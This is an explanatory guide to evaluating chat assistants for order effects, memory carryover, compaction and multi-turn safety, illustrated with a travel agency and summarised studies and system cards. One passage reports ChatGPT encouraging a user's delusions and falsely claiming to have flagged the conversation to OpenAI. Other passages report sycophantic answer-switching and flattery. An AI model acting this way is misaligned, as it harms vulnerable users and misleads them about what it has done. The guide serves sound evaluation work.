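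To check whether their effects were repeatable, Li and colleagues took the replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. In 71.7% of cases, all three runs had the same kind of result (better, unchanged or worse). But repeated success doesn't show that the replacement caused it. If the model normally succeeds 90% of the time and happened to fail in the recorded run, most reruns will succeed with or without the replacement.

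### Measuring how often a failure fixes itself

The test also needs a control, in which the tester replays the conversation from the same point with the original reply in place. The tester runs the control as many times as the edited version and subtracts one success rate from the other.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used this control to test how well models diagnose failures by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. The agents worked in a simulated online shop, handling refunds, recalls and damaged stock. For each failure, the diagnosing model chose one step and a replacement action. If a′ is the new action at step t, aₜ is the original action, and Y is 1 when the agent then completes the task and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

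average of Y(t, a′) − average of Y(t, aₜ)

with five runs of each. Before the test, the researchers reran every candidate failure and discarded those that succeeded more than 20% of the time without help. In the 62 that remained, the average was 3.5%. The most successful model, Grok 4.7, still raised the success rate by 51.3 points more than the control. Changing a single step can therefore rescue many failures that chance would not, at least on these tasks.

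How often failed runs succeed when replayed unchanged varies too much between tasks to borrow the rate from another study. *MASIF* (2026) tested seven setups in which several models work together. In one, which used maths problems, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged, and correcting a suspected mistake had no clear added benefit. In four others, corrections did substantially better than unchanged replays. Canale and Soulis cite a rate of 6.9% from *Repair or Resample?* (2026). If each failed run were replayed six times, a 6.9% rate would produce at least one success in 35% of cases, and a 42.1% rate would do so in 96%.

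Using the control at the same point also avoids mistaking an irrelevant early reply for the cause. When an early reply is replaced, the model rewrites all the later ones, and one of those may be the real cause. Shah (2026) describes this problem in *Causal Agent Replay* and suggests looking for the latest step at which a new attempt still clearly changes the outcome. The control deals with the problem more directly, because it keeps the original reply but the model still rewrites the later ones.

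Suppose the agency replays the Lisbon conversation 50 times in each condition. The table shows how often the final recommendation is over budget.

| Reply | Replaced | Kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (list of Lisbon hotels) | 15% | 45% | −30 points |
| Second (answer to the budget) | 50% | 55% | −5 points |

The margins of error are about 17 points for the first difference and 20 for the second, so the test gives good evidence that the first reply changed the outcome but little evidence about the second. Without the control, a tester who replaced the second reply once would have received a suitable hotel and blamed the wrong turn half the time.

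With only five runs of each version, the margin of error for a single reply could be as large as 62 points. Five runs may be enough for an average over many failures, as in ReplayRCA, but not for finding the cause of one failure. To save time, the tester can try every reply with a few runs, then test the most suspicious one with a fresh set of runs. The fresh runs matter because the best result in the first round was probably partly due to chance.

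### Choosing what to put in its place

"Acknowledged" is only one possible replacement, and others answer different questions.

| Replacement | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| "Acknowledged" | Whether anything in the reply mattered |
| A one-sentence summary | Whether its details mattered |
| A new reply from the same model | Whether another attempt at that turn would have helped |
| A corrected reply | Whether fixing a suspected mistake is enough |

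Replacing a reply with a summary disturbs the conversation less than replacing it with a neutral word. When Huang and colleagues replaced every earlier reply in real conversations with a one-sentence summary, the answers were often as good as those with the full history, and sometimes better. In the Lisbon conversation, the agency could substitute a corrected reply that lists hotels in several price ranges. If that works as well as "Acknowledged", the agency has found both a cause and a possible fix.

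Replacing one reply at a time can miss a mistake that appears twice. Suppose the assistant assumes in its first reply that the budget includes flights, and repeats the assumption in its third. Replacing either reply leaves the other in the history, so neither seems to matter. When a failure requires two separate mistakes, correcting either one prevents it, so each can seem fully responsible.

Shah handles both cases with the *Shapley value*, which is the average improvement from correcting a turn, taken over every order in which the tester could correct the turns. With the repeated mistake, correcting the first reply achieves nothing if the third is still wrong, and solves the problem if the third has already been corrected. Each reply therefore gets half the improvement, as does each of the two separate mistakes. Shah has tested the method only on artificial examples with known causes. In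 one example with two joint causes and an irrelevant step, it gave the causes 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step about 0.

Most testers can start by replacing replies in pairs, since six replies make only 15 pairs. If replacing two replies together changes the outcome but replacing either one alone does not, this suggests that both contain the same mistake.

### What the customer would have written instead

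Replay keeps the customer's recorded messages, but she might have written something else after a different reply. Suppose the assistant originally asked whether the budget included flights and she answered "Yes, it does." If the tester replaces the question with "Acknowledged", her answer no longer makes sense. A worse result could then come from the broken conversation rather than the loss of useful information.

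Li and colleagues accept this limit and describe their effects as conditional on the recorded messages. The limit probably matters less in their conversations than in ordinary ones, because their simulated users mainly supplied pieces of a fixed task. Huang and colleagues found that more than a third of user messages in real conversations can be understood without the earlier turns. Those messages would still be clear if an earlier turn were replaced, though a real customer might not have sent them.

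The tester can let a user simulator continue the conversation from the edited reply, and do the same from the original reply as a control. This needs more runs, because the simulator's messages vary too. If the tester finds the same turn with both the fixed messages and the simulator, they can be more confident that changing it would help real customers.

### Signs inside the model

Testers could save many runs if they could identify the responsible turn from the model's internal numbers. Li and colleagues looked for such a sign in Qwen3-14B. Within the same conversation, replacements that improved the result changed the model's internal state at later user messages slightly more than replacements that had no effect. The difference was only 0.003 on a measure where 0 means no change, and it reversed when they pooled all the tasks without adjusting for their mix.

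The model's attention to a reply, meaning how strongly it drew on that text in its calculations, didn't predict whether replacing the reply would help. Other signs appeared in only one kind of task. The researchers also tried restoring the original internal state after a helpful replacement to see whether the improvement would disappear, but the results were inconclusive.

Simhi and colleagues averaged the models' internal numbers for replies with a behaviour and for replies without it, then measured the angle between the two averages. Larger angles were associated with larger gaps in the transition tables (rank correlation 0.78 across 18 combinations of model and dataset). But when they shuffled the questions, the gaps shrank sharply while the angles stayed about the same, so the angle probably reflects how distinctly a model represents refusing or agreeing rather than how much one turn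 affects the next. Neither study found a sign as consistent as the internal "yes" or "no" direction that Armstrong identified. For now, replay is more reliable, and it also works on commercial models whose internal numbers are not public.

### Whether the start still matters after 20 turns

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) offers some indirect evidence on whether the effect of the first few turns fades in a long conversation, so that their order stops mattering. In the study, models debated 20 topics, such as zoos and the death penalty, usually for 20 turns. In one version, two copies of the same model argued opposite sides.

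The researchers converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, so that similar replies have similar numbers. When copies of the same model debated each other, the debates began alike whichever model was used, but ended with replies typical of that model. This also happened when the copies had no assigned sides, and repeated runs of selected debates ended with similar replies.

But the topic still mattered at the end. The researchers subtracted each topic's average before comparing the replies, which removes much of the difference between topics. Even so, for five of the eight models, replies on different topics were 1.3 to 2.6 times as spread out in the final turn as in the first. They became less spread out for the other three, Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5.

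A model's debate partner also influenced its final reply. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku influenced its partners the most, and they began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does.

No people took part in these debates, and the study varied the topic and the partner but not the order of the same messages. A model could also settle into its usual style and still use a wrong budget from the first turn. To test this directly, the agency can give the budget and the destination in both orders, follow them with the same 15 messages about restaurants and museums, and then ask which hotel to book. It can then compare the order effect with the one in the original three-turn conversation.

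## Testing memory and other state that outlasts the conversation

Opening a new chat before each run may not give a tester a clean start. Suppose the travel customer books a week in Lisbon in March and returns in June to ask about Rome. The June conversation has an empty history, but the assistant may have saved her 600-euro limit or be able to search the March chat, and the Lisbon booking is still in the agency's records. The order of whole conversations, or *sessions*, can then matter as much as the order of messages within one.

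### Saved memories and past chats

ChatGPT and Claude can both save notes about a user and look things up in earlier chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as other sources ChatGPT can draw on. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves notes by topic during a chat, so the next chat can use them immediately. This is on by default for individual users, so a tester who doesn't change the settings is testing with memory on.

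A preference from the first session can affect the second, but not the other way round. If the customer states different budgets in two sessions, the assistant may keep the first, the second or both.

Claude lists its saved topics in the settings, and a search of old chats appears in the conversation as a tool call. ChatGPT has a memory summary and sometimes shows sources below a reply. OpenAI warns that both can be incomplete, so an empty summary doesn't prove that nothing will carry over. Many of the obvious ways to reset memory leave something behind or change something else.

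| Control | What the tester should know |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT: turn Memory off | Past chats remain, and may produce new memories if the tester turns it back on |
| ChatGPT: delete a chat | A saved memory from that chat can remain |
| ChatGPT: unpersonalized temporary chat | This also turns off custom instructions and plugins |
| Claude: pause memory | The old memories return when the tester resumes it |
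| Claude: reset memory | Chat search has a separate switch |
| Claude: turn memory off for one chat | Later chats can still find this one by searching |
| Claude: incognito chat | Claude may be unable to create files or run code |

Temporary and incognito chats are imperfect controls because they change more than memory. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says safety features may still use limited information from earlier conversations, even when the chat is unpersonalized. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* says incognito chats in the newer version of Claude lose files and code, which could change an answer even if memory had no effect. A test account with no old chats, files or connected apps is a better control. A company testing its own assistant can give each run a new user ID and an empty memory.

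OpenAI warns that memory deletions and updates can be slow to take effect, and Claude's older memory system, which some business customers still have, rebuilds its summary every 24 hours. The tester should therefore leave the same interval between sessions in every run.

### Summaries that replace a long history

Developers can have the software replace a long history with a summary, a process both companies call *compaction*. According to Anthropic's *Compaction*, Claude writes the summary when the conversation approaches a set number of tokens, and the software then drops every message before the summary.

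Order can matter here because the conversation's length determines when the summary is made. If the customer gives her budget at the second turn, the summary may leave it out, but if she gives it just after the summary is made, the model receives her exact words. In Tannenbaum's study, nearly a third of answers based on a summary differed materially from those based on the full history.

A tester can look for the budget in Anthropic's summary. OpenAI returns an encrypted item instead, so the tester can judge it only by the assistant's later replies. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a separate request that compacts a conversation on demand, and *Automatic Context Compaction* (Navid, 2025) shows a command that makes Claude compact the conversation before the next turn.

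To test a summary, the tester copies a conversation, compacts one copy and asks the same question in both. They should repeat this with several newly made summaries, because each may keep different details. Ten answers based on one summary would test only that summary. The report should also record the software version, since AWS's *Compaction* lists two compaction mechanisms for Claude.

### Files and records changed by tools

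Bookings and other changes the assistant makes with tools carry over between sessions and between test runs, so an earlier session can limit what the assistant can offer in a later one. The tester finds these changes by comparing copies of the agency's records from before and after each session, and undoes them by restoring the copy made before the session.

Testers need more than the assistant's own account of what it did. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that removes old tool results from the history before Claude reads it, so the assistant may lose the result that confirmed a booking. The MERIT benchmark, described in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), scores the final state of the records instead of the assistant's answer. Its hardest tasks check whether the assistant acts on the latest value of a fact that has changed.

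### Switches between models

A product may use more than one model for the same customer. The customer may switch models from a menu, the company may replace a model between sessions, or the software may send difficult questions to a more capable model. The later model then reads replies or memories that the earlier one wrote. If the software chooses a model for each message, reordering the messages can also change which model answers first.

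A developer can record the model's name with every reply and should use the most specific name available, such as OpenAI's dated "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13" rather than "gpt-5.1". A tester can isolate the effect of switching models by taking a history from each model and having both models answer the final question after each history. The four combinations separate the effect of which model wrote the history from the effect of which model answers.

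### Planting a fact and looking for it later

The simplest way to test memory is to mention a fact in one session and check whether the assistant recalls it in the next. The fact should be hard to guess, such as "My walking group is called the Copper Herons," and it shouldn't be sensitive. Claude doesn't save health information by default, so it might not save a customer's remark about her mother's wheelchair.

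A new invented name in each run also checks the reset. If the assistant gives the ninth run's name in the twelfth, something survived. After planting the name, the tester opens a new session and uses one of three probes:

- "What is my walking group called?" tests recall.
- "Write a sign for my walking group's table at the hotel" tests whether the assistant uses the name when it should.
- "Which Rome hotels have a pool?" tests for unwanted influence, since the group has nothing to do with the answer.

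Each probe needs its own run, because the assistant might save something from the previous probe. If the assistant leaves the name off the sign, the tester can repeat the request with the name typed into the new session. If the sign then includes the name, the memory system probably failed to save or find it. If the name is still missing, the assistant had it and didn't use it.

In a test of correction, the customer says in a later session that the group is now called the Silver Otters, and the sign should use only the new name. In a test of deletion, the tester removes the fact and checks that the assistant behaves as it would with a customer who never mentioned it. In ChatGPT, this means deleting the saved memory, the chat it came from and any other copies. The option "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) presents Memora, a benchmark that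 also requires answers to avoid memories that are no longer valid.

To test for order effects, the tester runs two sessions in both orders and puts the probe in a third session. Reversing the first two sessions should change the answer if each gives a different name, but not if one gives a budget and the other a liking for sea views.

### Two sessions, two orders, memory on or off

A test can measure carryover between sessions with only two of them. In session F, the customer says she always wants a ground-floor room. In session H, she asks for a room in Rome. The agency runs each order 100 times with memory on and 100 times with it off, starting each run with a clean account. The invented results below show how often the assistant recommends a ground-floor room in session H.

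| | F, then H | H, then F | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on | 80% | 18% | 62 points |
| Memory off | 20% | 14% | 6 points |

When H comes first, the assistant can't know the customer's preference, so that column shows how often it suggests the ground floor anyway. With memory on, the 62-point difference measures all the carryover from F to H. Some of it may come from elsewhere, for example if the assistant added the preference to her booking profile. The memory-off row estimates that part, and subtracting it isolates carryover through memory:

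(80 − 18) − (20 − 14) = 56 points

The margin of error is about 15 points. Comparing only the 80% with the 20% would give a difference of 60 points, but switching memory on also raised the rate by 4 points when there was nothing to remember. The 6-point difference with memory off could easily be chance, since its margin of error is about 10 points. The agency can add a third row by clearing the memory between sessions. If clearing works, that row should resemble the one with memory off.

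### Whether order changes what a memory keeps

A memory with limited space has to discard or shorten some records, and which ones may depend on when they arrive. In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built memories from the same dated records in their original order and in reverse. They then put 63 questions to GPT-5.6 Luna about 29 users, who had only four to seven records each.

One memory grouped similar records and kept the last to arrive in each group. With this memory, reversing the records changed the answers 53 percentage points more often than repeating the same order did. It also raised accuracy by 44 points, because the useful records tended to be early in the original list and so arrived late when it was reversed. With a memory that kept only the three latest arrivals, reversing the records changed the answers 49 points more often than repeating the same order did, but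 raised average accuracy by only 3 points.

To check whether the missing records mattered, Xu and colleagues took cases in which a record that supported the right answer was missing under one order. They either put that record back or inserted an unhelpful one in its place, keeping the prompt length the same. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Supporting record | Grouping memory | Three latest records |
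|---|---|---|
| Kept | 87.5 | 94.0 |
| Lost | 21.0 | 26.9 |
| Put back | 88.1 | 91.7 |
| Replaced by an unhelpful one | 28.0 | 16.7 |

This is strong evidence that the lost record caused the errors in these cases. It doesn't show how often products lose such records, because the researchers designed the grouping memory to expose this fault and tested no commercial product. With a memory modelled on MemoChat, a published system that writes summaries, order changed the text the model received for all 63 questions but raised the flip rate by only 6 points. With A-MEM, another published system, order changed the memory's internal labels but not the text the model received.

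The same team gives a condition under which order cannot matter. In Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayLens*, the memory's state after records x₁ to xₙ is

S = s₀ + φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ)

where s₀ is the starting state and φ(x) depends only on the record x. A running total of what a customer has spent works this way, but a note of her latest budget does not. The team trained a program that adds up records in this way and another that updates its state after each record. On the original histories, the two made identical choices. When the researchers moved whole records to other positions, the first program's choices never changed, while 54% to 80% of the second's did.

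An agency that imports old chats can sort them by date before it builds the memory, so the chats always arrive in the same order and newer facts can replace older ones.

### What most memory benchmarks measure

In LoCoMo (2024) and LongMemEval (2025), a system receives many old sessions and answers questions about them, and most later benchmarks follow this pattern. *AMA* (2026) describes LoCoMo as ten conversations averaging 27 sessions and 16,600 tokens each. Current models can read a whole conversation of that length without a separate memory. Of LongMemEval's 500 questions, 78 concern facts that the user later changed. Its histories start at about 115,000 tokens, and those in BEAM (2025) reach 10 million.

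*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a memory helps an AI agent learn how particular websites work. The memory receives records of up to 500 earlier tasks, or about 115 million tokens, one task at a time. It then returns material that a separate model uses to answer 451 questions. Without the records, leading models got at most 14.1% right. The best memory, which has a coding agent search the records as files, reached 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the strongest conventional retrieval system. The test measures recall well, but it inserts each history in only one order.

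Low scores on such benchmarks often mean that the system failed to retrieve the necessary information from memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked this on LongMemEval, LoCoMo and two other benchmarks. The system failed to retrieve enough evidence and answered wrongly in 47% to 66% of all cases, while it had enough evidence and still answered wrongly in only 6% to 14%. A system could therefore improve its score greatly through better retrieval while still misusing what it retrieves.

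### When a memory changes an answer it shouldn't

MemSyco-Bench tests that second kind of failure. In one part, the user's past remarks point towards a wrong answer to a factual question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of these questions correctly without memory, 62% with the full earlier dialogue, and between 56% and 63% with each of seven memory systems. In another part, the user had changed a preference. The smaller Qwen3-8B received both the old and the new preference from the memory system A-MEM in 99% of cases, but answered only 24% of those correctly.

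In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) compared memory with an ordinary chat history. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view, then gave a model a related question with two or more possible answers. The table shows, as percentages, GPT-5.2's accuracy and how often it switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without context. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are commercial memory services.

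| What the model received | Moral questions: correct | Moral questions: switched | Science questions: correct | Science questions: switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier context | 94.8 | 1.0 | 87.9 | 1.3 |
| Chat history | 89.7 | 5.7 | 87.9 | 1.1 |
| Mem0 | 55.7 | 41.2 | 85.7 | 3.5 |
| MemOS | 62.3 | 34.3 | 86.3 | 2.6 |
| Zep | 78.6 | 18.1 | 85.7 | 3.7 |

The rates with no context come from asking the same questions again, so they show run-to-run variation. The moral results are far above that variation. Science accuracy barely changed, so a tester who used only science questions would have missed most of the problem.

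The researchers think the memory services often save the user's claim without the assistant's correction, and the results for Mem0 support this. The model switched answers on 43.7% of moral questions when the assistant had agreed with the user, and on 42.1% when it had challenged the user. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user also accepted the correction. A test of corrections should therefore include cases with and without the user's acceptance. The wording that introduces the memories to the model also accounted for part of the increase, so what the services save is not the only cause.

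*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher failure rates for 18 models. The median failure rate was 97% on questions where a stored belief might make the model agree with the user, and 53% on questions where a memory from one part of the user's life might intrude on another. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the benchmark is more useful for comparing models than for estimating everyday failure rates. It also includes 100 cases in which the model should use the memory. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the first two kinds of question, but Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the cases where using the memory is right.

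Reducing the unwanted influence of memories can also make an assistant worse at using the memories it needs. When Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate, its accuracy with the full dialogue rose by 31.6 points on questions where a memory conflicted with evidence. On requests that called for personal advice, the same instruction lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points across the memory setups they tested.

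## Judging an assistant that people already use

In May 2025, a ChatGPT user named Allan Brooks came to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands, and ChatGPT encouraged him for nearly a month. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to more than a million words. ChatGPT told Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, and that signals from his future self were evidence he couldn't die. It also urged him to contact the US National Security Agency.

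When Brooks realised what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. It claimed to be doing so, and a few hours later claimed to have submitted several critical flags. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it had stored.

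Nobody ran Brooks's messages in another order, so the case isn't evidence of an order effect, and one case can't show how common such conversations are. But it suggests two checks for anyone who must approve an assistant. One is to ask "Can you report this conversation to a person?" in a fresh conversation and again at the end of a long one, since the true answer is the same in both. The other is to send a serious complaint to the support team and see who answers.

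OpenAI acknowledged a related problem that August in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages.

To see whether order matters as well as length, a tester can keep the same messages but move the user's disclosure from near the start of the conversation to near the end. The assistant should answer the final request safely in both versions.

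### What the developers report

Developers publish *system cards*, documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes conversations in which another Claude model plays the user. Anthropic's experts write the user's personality, aims and tactics, and a conversation counts as a success only if Opus 5 behaves appropriately throughout.

The table gives the results for suicide and self-harm as percentages. The first column shows how often a model replied harmlessly to a single risky message. "API" means the model without a system prompt, and claude.ai is Anthropic's chat product.

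| Model | Single message, API | Whole conversation, API | Whole conversation, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28 | 69 (± 9) | 90 (± 9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80 | 63 (± 10) | 90 (± 6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34 | 58 (± 14) | 96 (± 6) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67 | 54 (± 14) | not available |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.28 | 61 (± 10) | 85 (± 7) |

A buyer who saw only the first column would think the problem was almost solved. But Opus 5's fall from 99% to 69% doesn't measure the effect of conversation history alone, because a whole conversation gives a model more chances to fail. If each reply had an independent 0.72% chance of failing, 31% of conversations of about 51 replies would contain a failure. The scores could also differ because the simulated users followed tactics and the graders used different criteria for conversations.

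Mythos 5 did best on single messages and worst in conversations, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure of the ranking. They are also too wide for a buyer to rule out a 5-point difference between two versions of a product.

The differences between the last two columns matter more to a company that builds its own product. Anthropic credits much of the improvement on claude.ai to safety instructions in the system prompt. Part of it may come from reasoning, which is always on for Opus 5 on claude.ai, while the API figures combine results with and without it. A travel agency that connects to the same model through the API, with its own system prompt, can't assume it will get the 90%. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also found large differences between the API and the chat interface in 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.

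OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports what share of the assistant's messages in simulated conversations comply with the rules, while Anthropic reports the share of conversations without a failure. If a model has 100 conversations of 20 replies each, and 30 of the conversations contain one bad reply, it would score 98.5% on OpenAI's measure and 70% on Anthropic's. A buyer who compares two companies' figures without checking whether they count messages or conversations could choose the worse model.

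For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI also took recent conversations between users and the previous model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write a new final reply to each. From these replies it estimated that 99.9534% would comply with its harassment policy, so about 1 in 2,100 would not. These conversations are much closer to everyday use than those with a simulated user who uses tactics. But the old model wrote the earlier replies, so the method can't show how the conversations would have gone if the new model had written them all. OpenAI adds that patterns of use change over time and that it is hard to reconstruct the full context of a real conversation.

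Some of OpenAI's newer tests depend directly on earlier messages. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intention. OpenAI reports significant gains over earlier models on these tests. It also ran them with a safeguard that gathers warning signs from a user's separate conversations.

Order should affect the reply in such cases, as it should when a budget changes. If a user describes a plan to hurt someone and then asks an innocent-sounding question, the assistant should be more careful than if the question came first. The same applies when the plan and the question come in separate sessions. OpenAI explains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that ChatGPT can now carry short safety summaries from one chat to another for a limited time.

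The same announcement reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates. If they are relative gains, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

OpenAI's clearest use of repeated runs is in testing GPT-6 Astra against people who deliberately try to defeat its safeguards. The model passes only if it stays safe in every one of a set number of attempts. This is a demanding standard, since a model that is safe in 99% of independent attempts would pass a test of ten attempts only about 90% of the time. A buyer could apply the same rule to ordinary scripts where a single failure would be serious.

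Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, lists evaluations in areas including reasoning, tool use and multilingual performance. Good results in these areas don't show how an assistant behaves as a conversation develops, and none of the listed evaluations compares two orders of the same messages. For any company's model, a buyer can ask how many turns the test conversations had, how many times the company ran each one, and whether it tried the same messages in another order.

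Figures from different cards are also hard to compare. Anthropic keeps revising its tests, including some of the multi-turn tests it updated for Claude Sonnet 5, so its results for older models change from one card to the next. Comparing models within one card is safer.

### Real conversations that went wrong later

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on real conversations between ChatGPT and users who had agreed to share them. They looked for behaviour that could make people too attached to an assistant, such as flattery, invented personal experiences, or not admitting to being an AI. Their main test covers 969 opening messages, about two-thirds rewritten from real ones. For each message, they listed the rules that models were liable to break and checked each reply against them, which gave 3,147 checks.

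For a second test, the researchers found 229 conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no rule but a later one did. At each turn, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. It failed a check if any of its replies broke the rule.

Grok 4.7 had the lowest failure rate of the 16 models, failing 20.1% of the checks on conversations and 13.8% on opening messages. GPT-6 Astra was second, failing 24.0% and 19.2% respectively. All 15 models that took both tests broke at least one rule in a larger share of conversations than of opening messages.

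This doesn't establish that models behave worse later in a conversation. If each reply failed 13.8% of the time, at least one of two independent replies would fail 26% of the time, already more than Grok's 20.1%. Huang, Zhu and colleagues say that the extra replies explain part of the increase. They also chose conversations in which ChatGPT had failed, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. Also running the later messages in fresh conversations would help isolate the effect of the history.

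The rankings are more useful to a buyer. They were similar in the two tests, with a rank correlation of 0.73. But Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to 11th and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th, mainly because they flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often in the continuations. A buyer who relied on opening messages would have overrated both models.

These conversations also contain ChatGPT's earlier replies rather than the tested model's own, and the researchers kept them in their original order. They have not published the conversations, so developers can't train models on them. A company can protect its own test conversations by not showing them to the supplier.

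*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, presented by Liu, Zheng and colleagues at ICML 2026, tested whether reminders help in longer conversations. The researchers invented nine users and gave each of them three conversations of 12 turns. In one, the assistant received periodic prompts meant to keep it grounded. In another, it received a one-time instruction to adopt a safety-minded persona, and in the third it received neither. Two language models scored each of the 27 conversations from −1 to 4 on how far it confirmed the user's unsupported beliefs.

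Periodic prompts lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no prompts (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73). The p-value was 0.0078, because only four of the 512 ways to assign plus or minus signs to the differences between the nine pairs of conversations give an average at least as far from zero as the one observed. This is fairly good evidence of a difference for these nine invented users, but they can't represent the people who use an assistant.

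The pilot found no clear difference between periodic prompts and the one-time instruction. The average gap was 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18, so a buyer has no reason yet to pay extra for repeated reminders. Each user had only one conversation under each policy, so run-to-run variation can't be separated from differences between users. The graders may also have recognised the policies. Liu and colleagues removed the prompts before grading, but a simple program could still identify the policy from the assistant's style 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by guessing.

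### Taking test conversations from real use

An organisation whose assistant is already in use has logs of how its own customers talk, which most researchers lack. These logs record which facts customers give, in which order, and how long they continue the conversation. A new assistant has no logs, but the organisation can use its human agents' past chats or run a small trial first.

A random sample would contain few long conversations. If 1% of conversations have more than 50 turns, a sample of 300 would include about three of them. The tester should therefore sample short and long conversations separately and weight the results by how common each kind is. Rare conversations with serious consequences, such as those with a customer in distress, also need their own group.

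A customer's travel dates, destination and mother's disability may identify her even after her name is removed. To protect her privacy, an employee who already has access to the logs can write down only the structure of each conversation, such as "destination, budget, two unrelated questions, access need, higher budget". Someone else then writes new messages with invented details. The supplier and the graders never see the original conversations.

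Rewriting loses some realism, though perhaps less than expected. Seven people compared real messages with ones that models had rewritten for EUDAIMONIA. When the rewritten message had passed a check for naturalness, they picked out the real one only 29% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so these rewritten messages seemed more human than the real ones.

The rewriting still affected the results. GPT-4o failed 34.8% of checks on real messages and 42.2% on rewritten ones, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate fell from 39.9% to 30.8%. The rewritten messages covered a different mix of topics, and the researchers wrote them to provoke failures, so a neutral rewrite might change less. Across 26 models, the two sets of rates correlated at 0.92. Rewritten messages are therefore reasonable for comparing assistants, but they give a poor estimate of how often one will fail in real use.

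### Choosing orders and setting limits

A company can decide whether to approve an assistant without testing every possible order. It can start with the fact that would be most harmful for the assistant to ignore, and place it early, in the middle and late in the conversation. For the travel agency, this is probably the need for step-free access. A hotel 20 euros over budget is an annoyance, but the customer's mother may be unable to enter a hotel with stairs. The agency should also test the most common order in its logs and a case where order should matter, such as when the customer changes the budget.

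Before seeing any results, the agency then sets a minimum success rate for every order and a maximum difference between orders. It can base these limits on the performance of whatever it would use instead of the assistant. If its human agents recommend a suitable hotel 90% of the time whatever order customers use, it would be hard to justify accepting 75% from the assistant for any order.

The approval rule also has to cover cases where the margin of error includes the minimum. The cautious rule is to approve an order only if the whole 95% interval is above the minimum, and to run more conversations if the interval includes it.

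Serious failures need a separate limit and many more runs. If an assistant makes no unauthorised bookings in 50 independent conversations, the true rate could still be almost 6%. With none in 300, the upper limit is about 1%. (In general, it is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.)

### An assistant that passes on average and fails in one order

Suppose the agency writes 300 requests based on its logs, all from customers who need step-free access. It runs each request in three orders, making 900 conversations. It has set three requirements for success rates. The average, weighted by how often customers use each order, must be at least 90%. No order may be below 85%, and no two orders may differ by more than 5 percentage points. The results are invented.

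| Access need mentioned | Share of customers | Suitable hotel | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 97% | 95–99% |
| In the middle | 20% | 96% | 94–98% |
| Last | 10% | 78% | 73–83% |

The weighted average is

0.7 × 97 + 0.2 × 96 + 0.1 × 78 = 94.9%

The assistant passes easily on this measure, and even the simple average of the three orders is just over 90%. But it fails when customers mention the access need last, because the whole interval is below 85%. The 19-point difference between the best and worst orders is also far above the limit.

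With 10,000 such customers a year, the assistant would recommend an unsuitable hotel to about 510 of them. About 220 of those 510 would be among the 1,000 customers who mention the access need last, so a tenth of the customers would receive 43% of the unsuitable recommendations.

The agency could reject the assistant, or have it ask about access needs before it recommends anything. It could also add a form that collects the access need at the start of every conversation. After any change, the agency should test all three orders again with new requests, since a fix for one order can make another worse.

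When testers try many orders, the worst result may be low partly by chance. If an assistant succeeds 90% of the time in each of six orders and the tester runs each order 100 times, the lowest of the six results will be about 86% on average. Testers should therefore do a fresh set of runs in the order with the lowest result and report the new result beside the average across all orders.

### How much the test costs

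Short conversations are cheap to run. Suppose the system prompt has 1,000 tokens and each completed turn adds 300. The model reads the whole history at every turn, so a five-turn conversation requires about 8,000 input tokens. At an assumed price of 3 euros per million tokens, the input for all 900 conversations would cost about 22 euros.

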